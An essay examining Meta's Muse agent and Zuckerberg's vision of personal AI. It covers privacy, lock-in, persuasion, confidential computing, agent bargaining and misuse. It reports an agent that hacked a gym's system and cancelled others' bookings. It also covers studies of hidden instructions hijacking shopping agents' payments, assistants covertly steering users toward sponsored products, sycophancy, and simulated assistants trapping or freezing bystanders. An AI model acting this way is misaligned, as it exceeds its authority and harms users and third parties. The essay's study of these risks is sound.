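Meta's glasses take a photo when the wearer presses a button or asks for one, and their microphones listen for the words "Hey Meta". In April 2025, Meta told owners that AI features that use the camera would stay on unless they turned off "Hey Meta". Ordinary photos go to the wearer's phone, and Meta says it doesn't train its AI on photos stored there. If she asks the assistant what she is looking at, the image goes to Meta's servers. Her voice recordings also go to the servers, and Meta may keep them for up to a year. Since the April change, she can't turn off this storage, but she can delete the recordings one by one.

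People may also see the footage. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi, employed by a contractor called Sama, had labelled video from the glasses to help train Meta's AI. The workers described seeing bank cards, people on the toilet and people having sex. One recalled a video in which a man left his glasses on a bedside table and they filmed his wife changing. Meta replied that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, and that it filters this material, for example by blurring faces. The workers said the blurring sometimes failed. Their accounts don't show how common such footage is, but some of the people filmed clearly didn't know that a stranger would watch it.

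Muse has so far learned about its users mainly from their accounts. If someone signs up with an existing Meta account, Muse automatically connects to any Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts she manages together, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Muse stores what it collects on her virtual machine, but Sheasha writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that limited data leaves the machine for "inference and telemetry", that is, to run the AI model and report on how the software is working. To summarize an email, for example, the model has to receive its text.

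Meta may use what people tell Muse to improve its AI unless they turn this off. Meta says it first removes details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and that it doesn't use interactions containing private messages. But removing a name does not always hide who someone is. If a user tells Muse that her sister, the only vet in a small town, is getting divorced, people there could work out who she means. PolitiFact found in November 2025 that people who used the Meta AI chatbot or posted publicly had no way to opt out of training.

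The rules differ most on advertising. On 16 December 2025, Meta began to use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see, so someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. The change also covered what people say and show to the assistant through their glasses. Meta excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. People elsewhere could avoid the change only by not using Meta AI. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects to target advertisements. For Muse, Meta promises not to share conversations or the contents of the virtual machine with its advertising systems.

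| | Meta AI, including on glasses | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Voice recordings from glasses for up to a year, unless the wearer deletes them | On the user's virtual machine, with a reset that deletes everything |
| Training | Yes, with no opt-out according to PolitiFact | Yes by default, but users can turn it off |
| Advertising | Yes, in most countries | Not shared with advertising systems |

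A wearer who asks Meta AI about running shoes may therefore see shoe advertisements on Instagram, while asking Muse the same question should not lead to such advertisements. As Muse arrives on the glasses, she will need to know which assistant is answering. Meta may also learn about her shoes from the shop that sells them, because many shops report their sales to Meta to target advertisements better. Meta's promise about Muse covers her conversations and stored data, but not what a shop reports after Muse has bought something there.

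The promise is valuable, but Meta could change it. Meta began using conversations with Meta AI for advertising about two years after the assistant launched. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter of 2026, yet the word "advertising" never appears in Zuckerberg's essay, as PPC Land points out. Users can sometimes make Meta reverse a decision. In July 2026, Meta launched a feature that used people's Instagram posts for its new image generator, then withdrew it in less than a week because so many people objected, according to Kaspersky's *Meta briefly let its AI train on Instagram posts… before backpedaling*. But people could see that feature working, and they would have much more trouble noticing a change in how Meta chooses advertisements.

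### Years of memory that stay behind

The longer an agent works for someone, the harder it is to replace. Muse's users can read, edit and delete what it remembers, so they could copy some of it into another agent by hand. Rivals such as Anthropic make this easier. People can bring memories to Claude by asking their old chatbot to write down what it knows about them, though it may omit things.

Muse also builds things that a list of memories would leave out. According to Sheasha, it can write its own tools, develop new skills and make connectors for services that Meta doesn't support. A user with an unusual heating system might have a small program that lets Muse control it. After three years she might have twenty such programs, which another agent might not be able to run.

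Suppose she considers a rival that would be better once it knew her. Muse makes four mistakes a month. The rival would make ten a month for the first six months and two a month after that. After six months she would have put up with 36 more mistakes than if she had stayed with Muse, and at two fewer mistakes a month, she would need another 18 months to make up the difference. Many people would reasonably stay with the worse agent.

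European data protection law gives people a right to take their data to another service, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions a company has drawn from that data. A user could demand the record of her purchases, but not necessarily Muse's conclusion that she spends more when she is tired. An agent can reasonably know its user well, but that knowledge makes it hard to replace. A family doctor who has treated a patient for 20 years is hard to replace too, but the patient's next doctor can ask for the notes. An agent's supplier could similarly export the agent's memories and tools in a format that other agents can read.

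### What an assistant can do with what it knows

An agent that knows when its user is lonely or short of money could use those moments to help her or to sell her something. Researchers have begun to test how much more influence an AI has when it has personal information about someone, and their results conflict.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either a person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them, though the data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 26% to 161%. An 81% increase in the odds would raise an even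 chance of success to about 64%. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a person.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Using personal information to tailor the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point of persuasion. Training a model to persuade had a much larger effect, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

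Shopping is closer to what Muse does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had about 2,000 people choose an e-book using either an ordinary search page or an AI assistant. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. About 22% of the people who used the search page chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those whose assistant tried to persuade them. Most didn't notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. The assistant had no long record of its users, so a supplier may not need to know much about someone to influence what she buys. But choosing an e-book is low-stakes, and people might resist more if an assistant recommended a mortgage.

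In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang and colleagues tested a chatbot that put advertisements in its answers, tailored to the user and the conversation. Many of the 179 participants failed to notice the advertisements, and people tended to prefer the answers with hidden advertisements. This weakens the idea that users will abandon an agent that serves somebody else, because they may like its answers better.

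For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that giving a model a profile of its user often made it more likely to agree with her. An agent could therefore become a worse adviser as it learns more about its user, even if its supplier isn't trying to sell her anything or manipulate her.

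None of these experiments gave an assistant years of messages and video, so they can't show how much influence such an agent would have. A detailed record might help the agent most with timing. With access to a man's glasses and accounts, it could find out which evening he had argued with his wife and checked his bank balance four times, which a lender couldn't learn from a few facts about his age and education. Whether the agent then offered him a loan or suggested that he wait until morning would depend on how its supplier had trained it.

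### The people in front of the glasses

The user of a personal agent has at least agreed to its terms, but her dinner guests and the strangers on her train haven't.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system that used ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses to find personal information about strangers. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a computer detected faces in the stream and sent each one to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other photos of the same person online. A language model inferred the person's name from the pages where those photos appeared, and the system looked up the name on a people-search site. Within a minute or two, an app on the wearer's phone could show the stranger's name, home address and relatives. In a demonstration video, one of the students greets a stranger as if they had met before.

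Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their program, and they published instructions for how people could remove themselves from the databases it used. Meta's software did not identify anybody, and someone could identify people the same way with a phone, but people usually notice a phone pointed at their face. The glasses have a small light that shows when they are recording, which helps only if people see it and know what it means. In October 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light for $60.

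In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its glasses. The feature, known internally as "Name Tag", would identify people and provide information about them through Meta's AI assistant. One option was to recognize only people the wearer knew through a Meta service, and another was to include strangers with public Instagram accounts. The newspaper also quoted an internal memo from 2025 that recommended launching while groups likely to object were busy with other concerns. Meta responded that it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything. In 2021, the company had shut down an earlier system that recognized people in Facebook photos, and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It later paid Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had collected such data without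 permission.

Face recognition could help a blind man know which of his friends has walked in. Meta could offer this by recognizing only people who have agreed to it. Recognizing everyone with a public Instagram account would include people who have not agreed. A hairdresser, for example, may keep her account public to attract customers without wanting a stranger on a bus to know her name.

Meta also gets information about other people without face recognition. PolitiFact reports that Meta may train its AI on information about people who have no Meta account if that information appears in someone else's public post. In a statement quoted by DeleteMe, a company that sells data removal, Meta said that it doesn't train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. One member of a family group can therefore share the messages without the others' agreement. Similarly,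 Muse's users can tell it to forget a person, but that person may not know that Muse has stored information about them.

Meta has had a serious failure of this kind before. In 2018 it acknowledged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz (Fortune, 2026). Only about 270,000 people had installed the quiz. Most of the others were their friends, whose data Facebook had let the app collect. Facebook later stopped apps from collecting friends' data this way, but an agent that reads its user's messages necessarily reads what her friends wrote to her.

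### A mode that Meta cannot read

Zuckerberg's answer to privacy concerns is the encrypted mode he promised in his essay, for which only the user would hold the key. When Meta launched Muse, it said it would add the mode later in 2026 as Muse Confidential VM. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) makes clear that the launch did not include it. Until it arrives, users have to rely largely on Meta's own rules about who may look at their data.

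Ordinary encryption isn't enough for an AI agent. WhatsApp can carry a message it cannot read because only the phones at each end need to read it. An AI model has to read a question to answer it, so the computer that runs the model needs the text. Confidential computing tries to make that computer unreadable to its owner. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a version for chatbots that works roughly like this:

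1. The user's device and the remote computer agree on a temporary secret key.
2. The remote computer proves that it has a genuine chip running in its protected mode. This proof is called attestation.
3. The device encrypts the question and sends it.
4. The computer decrypts the question only inside the protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and runs the model there.
5. It encrypts the answer before sending it back.

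They found that with a large enough model, the extra protection caused almost no delay. The data is still readable while the model processes it, but only inside an environment closed to the company's staff and its other software.

Meta already uses this approach in WhatsApp, under the name Private Processing, for tasks such as summarizing unread messages (Meta, 2025). It has since launched Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for Meta AI in which messages disappear by default. The mode runs on protected AMD and Nvidia chips, according to *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*. So the technology works for short conversations. Muse is harder to protect because it stores data for years and keeps working while its user is asleep. Encrypting the virtual machine would not be enough to protect that data if the model that receives it ran on an ordinary server.

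Outside companies make the WhatsApp system more trustworthy. NCC Group (2025), a security company that Meta hired to assess the system, explains that Cloudflare keeps public logs of the approved software, while Fastly passes requests between users and Meta. A public log would make it harder for Meta to secretly give one person an altered version. A relay can hide who sent a request, so Meta cannot easily single out a user. But people still have to trust the chips. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from protected AMD and Intel processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Meta has physical access to its own servers, so it would have to guard them against its own staff.

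A well-built private mode would still be a major improvement. It could keep contractors from watching footage, keep conversations out of advertising systems and leave Meta with much less to hand over to a government. But it would not stop a biased agent from steering its user, because attestation can confirm which model is running but not whether its advice is honest. If Meta trained Muse to prefer hotels that paid a commission, Muse could use all its data about a user to recommend those hotels from inside a sealed machine, without Meta learning anything about her. Independent testers would have to use their own accounts to look for the bias.

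Encryption doesn't protect the information that an agent sends out, either. An agent booking a hotel has to share the guest's name, and a malicious email could trick it into sending the user's bank details to a thief. Sheasha writes that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that attackers would try this, and that the company pays up to $130,000 for a report of such an attack that works against one user. Mistakes are also harder to investigate if the company can't see what happened. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems for private AI systems.

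A private mode doesn't make it easier to leave, either. The memories and tools would still work best with Muse, and if the user lost the only key, Meta presumably couldn't recover them.

The private mode would give some protection to people who never consented to being recorded, since Meta could no longer look at their faces or read their messages through someone else's agent, but the wearer still could. If a man used his glasses to follow his former wife's movements, the private mode would hide his recordings from Meta, and she would be even less likely to find out about them.

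## Whether equal access to agents balances people's power

When an agent improves one person's chances in a contest, it makes someone else's worse, although Zuckerberg expects everyone to benefit from AI tutors, lawyers and business tools alike. If two neighbours with good AI lawyers sue each other over a fence, one of them will still lose. They can both learn Spanish from good AI tutors, though, because neither learns less when the other is learning too.

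### What everyone can gain at once

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg promises everyone a tutor with unlimited patience, and says students would get extra help that today goes only to children whose parents can pay. Inequality between agents matters least in this part of his argument. Suppose a free tutor lets a girl learn algebra in six months instead of a year, while a paid one lets her classmate learn it in three months. She finishes after him but still saves six months. Likewise, an agent that translates a letter from a hospital or drafts a simple will is useful even if other people have better ones.

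An AI tutor has to do more than give answers, though. In a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some of them practise maths with an ordinary chatbot. Those students later scored 17% lower in an exam without the chatbot than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

Learning can also become a contest when students apply for something scarce. The economist Fred Hirsch wrote in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) about "positional goods", whose value to a person depends on how much other people have. If a university has 500 places and every applicant improves equally, the extra knowledge is still worth having, but the same 500 people get in.

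Zuckerberg's business example also mixes shared gains with rivalry. If two bakeries use agents to waste less flour, their customers get cheaper bread even if neither bakery wins customers from the other. If the agents mainly write advertisements to win each other's customers, both bakeries may spend more and sell the same amount. He is right that an economy could serve customers better if every business had superintelligence than if only one company did. But this depends on businesses competing on price and quality, and on small ones surviving against rivals with more money for compute.

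### A contest in numbers

Economists often model a contest by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Suppose a homeowner and her insurer are in a dispute over storm damage to her roof, and her strength is 1 and the insurer's is 2. She has a one in three chance of winning. The table shows how different agents would change her chances.

| | Homeowner's strength | Insurer's strength | Homeowner's chance | Insurer's chance |
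|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1 | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Agents multiply both strengths by 10 | 10 | 20 | 33% | 67% |
| Agents multiply hers by 10 and the insurer's by 50 | 10 | 100 | 9% | 91% |
| Agents add 10 to both | 11 | 12 | 48% | 52% |

If agents make a policyholder and her insurer each ten times stronger in a dispute, her chance of winning stays the same. If the insurer's agent is better, her chance is much smaller than before, even though she is ten times stronger. A company that measured success by how many people had agents would count both cases as successes.

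The last row is closest to what Zuckerberg has in mind. If a superintelligent lawyer is so good that the user's own skill hardly matters, it adds the same large amount to both sides and nearly closes the gap. But the insurer could give its agent more compute, thousands of old claims to learn from and a department to check its work, all of which would multiply what the agent can do.

Courts also consider who is right, which the table leaves out. Suppose the homeowner's case is twice as good as the insurer's, but the insurer's lawyers are four times as good as hers. Multiplying the merits by the quality of the lawyers gives her a strength of 2 against the insurer's 4, so she again has one chance in three. With equally good lawyers, she would have two chances in three, because only the merits would differ. Zuckerberg's thought experiment therefore holds if everyone has an equally good lawyer,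 but not necessarily if everyone just has a lawyer. If her agent multiplied her strength by 10 and the insurer's agent multiplied its strength by 50, her chance would fall from one in three to one in eleven.

Two sides with equal agents can still waste money. Suppose the claim is worth $10,000 and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on compute. Each side does best by spending $2,500 if the other does the same. They then have even chances, but together they have spent half the value of the claim. They would also have even chances if each spent $25. But if only the homeowner cut back to $25, her chance would fall to 1%. Cheaper compute wouldn't reduce their spending, because both sides would buy more of it.

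A court can limit how many pages each side may file, so that having more compute doesn't let one side file more. Two very good agents might also predict the verdict accurately enough for both sides to settle in an afternoon. This would support Zuckerberg's hope for more efficient justice, although the homeowner's settlement would still reflect her chance of winning.

### What happens when unequal agents bargain

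In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models haggle over 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and houses) for up to 30 rounds. The seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Nine models each played both roles against every model, including themselves.

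To measure the financial effect of unequal agents, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. When buying from the strong model, the weak models paid 1–2% more than the strong model did. When selling to it, they received 7–14% less than the strong model did.

For someone buying a $30,000 car, 2% is $600. The loss can hurt a seller far more, because these percentages apply to the price, not the profit. If the car cost the dealer $25,000, a 7% lower price would cut the dealer's profit from $5,000 to $2,900.

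The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was selling, changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. So a shopper who paid for a better agent might gain little, because the price would depend mostly on the shop's agent. An ordinary person selling a used car would have much more to gain from a good agent.

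Weak agents were also worse at following instructions. The smaller Qwen model went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in less than 2%. Several buyers' agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. A richer user therefore doesn't always get a better deal, since a large budget can make an agent bargain less.

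The researchers gave the models simple instructions. The models are now old, and GPT-3.5 was already outdated at the time. Each buyer also faced only one seller, so an agent could refuse a bad offer but couldn't try another seller.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where agents for up to 100 customers could shop around among the agents of 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with live music, at the lowest price. When the researchers gave customers' agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal result. They did worse when they had to do the searching themselves, and longer lists of results generally made their choices worse.

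The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a business that answered first a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A family restaurant could have the same agent as a large chain, offer better food for less, and still lose because the chain's computers replied sooner. This may be a fixable fault in the models of 2025, but while it lasts, businesses with the same agents would not have an equal chance of winning customers.

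Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat, for example by inventing awards or hiding instructions to customers' agents in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business. The researchers tested the models in separate runs, so they didn't measure how customers with weak agents fare in a market where others have strong ones. But a dishonest business would presumably look for the customers whose agents are easiest to fool.

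### Whether people notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings, whereas both of those studies used simulated customers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and made deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

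Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In the market that counted and one of the others, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People didn't know which model they had.

For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was 12–13% of the average price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

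People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily happen by chance.

This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that people will abandon agents that serve them badly. The participants could compare four sets of results, while an ordinary customer sees only one. But they had little reason to care about a few dollars, and 28 people are too few to detect a modest preference. Someone who lost $5,000 on a house might look more closely, but would still have to find out what a better agent could have got.

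Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with volunteers. The buyers and sellers were colleagues, who may have bargained more gently than strangers would. Anthropic also sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has an interest in showing that a better model is worth paying for. Still, its results are consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues, who tested none of Anthropic's models.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference in Project Deal, so people with Haiku couldn't make up for having a weaker model by giving it tougher instructions. But Anthropic notes that Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra found that people's own characteristics and how they instruct an agent do affect how well it performs. If that holds more widely, two people with the same agent could still get different deals.

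### More lawsuits without more wins

Many people already use AI in place of a lawyer, so courts provide some evidence from real disputes. American federal courts let people sue without a lawyer, which is called filing *pro se*. People filed an average of about 23,000 new pro se suits a year between 2005 and 2022, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). They filed 31,478 in 2024, 41,490 in 2025, and 29,323 in 2026 by May.

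Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that the share of civil cases involving people without lawyers, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year after staying at around 11% for two decades. The increase came mainly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a complaint mostly needs a clear story in the right form. There was essentially no increase in patent or securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise.

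In a sample of 1,600 complaints, AI-detection software flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints written before capable chatbots existed. None of this proves that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. But it is hard to think of another change that would have ended twenty years of stability so suddenly.

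More people are going to court without lawyers, but few of them win. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says such wins are "still very, very, very rare", so he thinks it is unclear whether access to justice has improved. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints from people without lawyers and identified those whose style suggested AI use. These complaints cited more law than the others but were no more likely to win, and judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest.

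AI may have helped people file weak cases that they would otherwise have dropped, so the additional dismissals may reflect the weakness of those cases more than any harm AI drafting did to good ones. The complaints that looked AI-written also came more often from people who had not sued before in Cohen-Sasson's sample, so they are not just the work of a few people who sue constantly.

The extra cases create work for everyone else. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (the motions, responses, orders and hearings a court records) in the first 180 days of cases without lawyers. By mid-2025, each court had 158% more of these entries than before capable chatbots were available. Cases did not finish sooner. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, so a court that receives more motions mostly has to take longer or spend less time on each one.

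Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that better AI will not by default get people the legal results they want for less money. They identify three obstacles, as listed by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026): regulation, the contest between the two sides, and human oversight. Rules on who may practise law can keep AI services from the public. If one side can write twice as many motions, the other has to answer them. The people who check the work, including judges, can read only a limited amount, and they make mistakes.

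Zuckerberg can fairly reply that many people now lose without a contest. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that more than 70% of American debt collection suits, in places with data, ended in a default judgment, usually because the person being sued never answered. In the contest model, a defendant who doesn't answer has a strength of 0, so any working agent would help. An agent that gave her a strength of 1 against the debt collector's 2 would raise her chance of winning from zero to one in three.

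Agents may do most to balance power in state and local courts, because they would help defendants who today don't even turn up. These courts handle over 90% of civil cases, including most debt and eviction cases. Studies of people who start federal lawsuits can't measure this benefit.

### When helping one person hinders another

The homeowner and her insurer know they are in a dispute. An agent can also harm a bystander, someone who didn't choose it and doesn't direct it, even when no one intends a conflict. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few meeting rooms, which serves the manager well but leaves the rest of the team with nowhere to meet.

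To study such effects, they use a measure called empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Imagine a man in a room with four doors to four different places, who picks a door at random. If you know which door he tried, you know where he will end up. His empowerment is two bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to single out one of four equally likely places. If two of the doors are locked, he stays in the room whenever he tries either of them, and his empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If all four are locked, he always stays in the room, and his empowerment is zero.

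In symbols, empowerment is I(A; S), the mutual information between a person's actions A over a fixed number of steps and the state S of the world at the end, given where they started. Yang and colleagues add it up over a whole episode, with slightly less weight on later moments, to get a total J. They then compare a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same place:

D = J(bystander, with the reference assistant) − J(bystander, with the trained assistant)

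If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Calculating D doesn't require knowing what the bystander wants, which is useful because an assistant rarely knows. But the measure also counts choices the bystander would never make, so losing the door to a broom cupboard lowers his empowerment as much as losing the door to the street.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They define a tradeoff action as one that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, each by at least a set amount, compared with the reference assistant. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often, and the resulting loss exceeds any gain to the bystander from the rest of its behaviour, the bystander is worse off overall. For example, if 20 additional tradeoff actions each lower his empowerment by 0.1 bits, he loses 2 bits. If he gains at most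 1.5 bits in other ways, he ends up at least 0.5 bits down. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, and it shows how small favours to a user can add up to a large loss for someone else, but not how often they do.

### What the assistants did in a simulated world

Yang and colleagues tested how often this happens in a simulated 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal by the shortest path, score a point and get a new goal. An assistant learns by trial and error to help only the user. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment, and others to work out the user's goal and help the user reach it.

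They tested each of four sets of abilities in 100 random layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximize the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

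None of the assistants had a reason to harm anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him did nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when he moved near the user.

More capable assistants sometimes did the bystander less harm. When the goal was the user's empowerment, assistants that could move any box were less harmful than those that could reach only the nearest ones, perhaps because they had more ways to help without getting in anyone's way. The choice of goal mattered most when assistants could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, while one that maximizes empowerment already accounts for his wandering.

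They also tried an assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 further layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant devoted to the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the other 48%. But the user scored fewer points, while the bystander scored more. A company selling such an agent would be asking customers to pay for something that sometimes puts a stranger's interests ahead of their own. It would also have to decide how much weight to give each stranger, which would be harder in a crowded station than on a grid with one bystander.

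The range of 27–96% is a poor guide to how often real agents would harm bystanders. The grid is tiny, so people are bound to get in each other's way. The layouts also start with boxes hemming in the user, and any fall in empowerment counts, however small. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random, rather than no assistant, and it sometimes moves a box out of the bystander's way by luck. Empowerment is estimated by letting everyone move at random after the first step, which shows how boxed in the bystander is but doesn't fully capture how the assistant would respond to him. The bystander also never learns from experience or complains, as a colleague with nowhere to meet surely would.

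The bystander's lack of an assistant matters even more for Zuckerberg's plan. The study is further evidence that alignment to the user doesn't protect other people, but Zuckerberg proposes to give the bystander an agent too. That agent might move the boxes back, the two agents might block each other's users until neither user could get anywhere, or the agents might agree to take turns.

### An experiment that gives everyone an agent

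Researchers could test this by adding a second assistant to the same simulated world and comparing five versions of each layout:

- nobody has an assistant
- only the user has one
- the user and the bystander have equally capable assistants
- both have assistants, but the user's is more capable
- both have equally capable assistants that also give some weight to the other person

The version without assistants is essential because it would show whether assistants could leave both people worse off than having none. If equal assistants left both people better off, but unequal ones left the bystander worse off than having none, giving everyone an agent would not be enough unless the agents were similar in quality.

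An experiment with people would be more convincing. Project Deal had no market in which people did their own haggling, so it can't show whether people with Haiku agents did better or worse than they would have without an agent. Researchers could set up 60 separate markets and randomly assign each one to have no agents, equal agents, or a mixture of strong and weak agents. They would need to randomize whole markets rather than individuals, because one person's agent changes the prices that everyone else in the market gets.

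The stakes should be high enough for people to care, such as a month's rent or a used car, and the markets should include businesses that can buy extra compute. The most useful comparison would be between people with weak agents in the mixed markets and similar people in the markets without agents. If those with weak agents did better, Zuckerberg's plan could work despite considerable inequality between agents. If they lost money and didn't notice, people could be worse off in a world where everyone has an agent and still be satisfied with theirs.

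## Harmful users and the people they can hurt

404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* reports that an Australian man asked his AI agent to sign him up for gym classes, and the agent hacked the gym's reservation system and cancelled other people's bookings. The man presumably didn't intend this. Better engineering can prevent such accidents, but it can't settle what an agent should do for a user who wants to hurt someone. Zuckerberg's essay has a section on misuse, so 404 Media's complaint that he never considers such users is unfair. But his answer there depends on some people having much more than a personal agent.

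### When the user's goal is to hurt someone

A man might ask his agent to find his former wife's new address because he needs to send her court papers, or because he intends to attack her. An agent that shared his goals and values would help him in either case, since he may sincerely believe she deserves to be attacked. Any reason to refuse would have to come from something other than his goals and values.

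The "legal and safety boundaries" in Meta's essay would allow such refusals, despite Zuckerberg's objection to centrally set values. But someone has to set those boundaries, and the law sets only some of them. It forbids stalking but doesn't specify how strong the signs of stalking should be before an agent refuses to look up an address.

Suppose 100,000 people ask for a former partner's address and 100 of them are dangerous. An agent that correctly flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others would turn away 90 dangerous people and 1,998 harmless ones. A stricter agent would protect more former partners but also turn away more parents who are owed child support. Engineers can reduce the error rates, but choosing between the remaining errors is a value judgment, and Meta would be making it centrally if it chose for everyone who uses Muse.

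Human representatives work under similar limits. A lawyer may not help her client commit a crime, and in most American states she may break confidentiality to prevent a death or serious injury. Courts and professional bodies write these rules, so neither the lawyer nor the client can change them for a particular case. A personal agent could follow the same kind of rules, and most users would probably accept them.

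Enforcing them would conflict with two of Zuckerberg's other promises. He wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse AI, but he also promises a private mode in which Meta can't see what anyone is doing. The agent could still refuse a request in that mode, but Meta couldn't notice that someone was working towards an attack through a series of innocent-looking requests. The other promise, open weights, is a bigger problem, because users can remove a model's refusals altogether.

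### A defence that needs more than equal access

Zuckerberg's main answer is that defenders will be stronger than attackers. The police and the armed forces already have more weapons and intelligence than criminals. He writes that with AI, defenders will also have more compute, so they can get more intelligence out of the same models, and they will sometimes have better models too.

He adds a specific defence for each kind of threat. In computer security, he argues that open-source software has proved safer because more people can find and fix its flaws. Labs would also give the government unfinished versions of new models (training checkpoints) and engineers to help it repair critical systems before releasing the finished models to the public. Against biological and chemical weapons, he would rely mainly on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge,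 and on developing and approving treatments faster.

These are sensible measures. But he also writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", which implies that giving everyone a superintelligent agent isn't enough and that the people who protect the public need something better. That fits poorly with his thought experiment about cybersecurity, in which systems become secure because everyone has the same capability.

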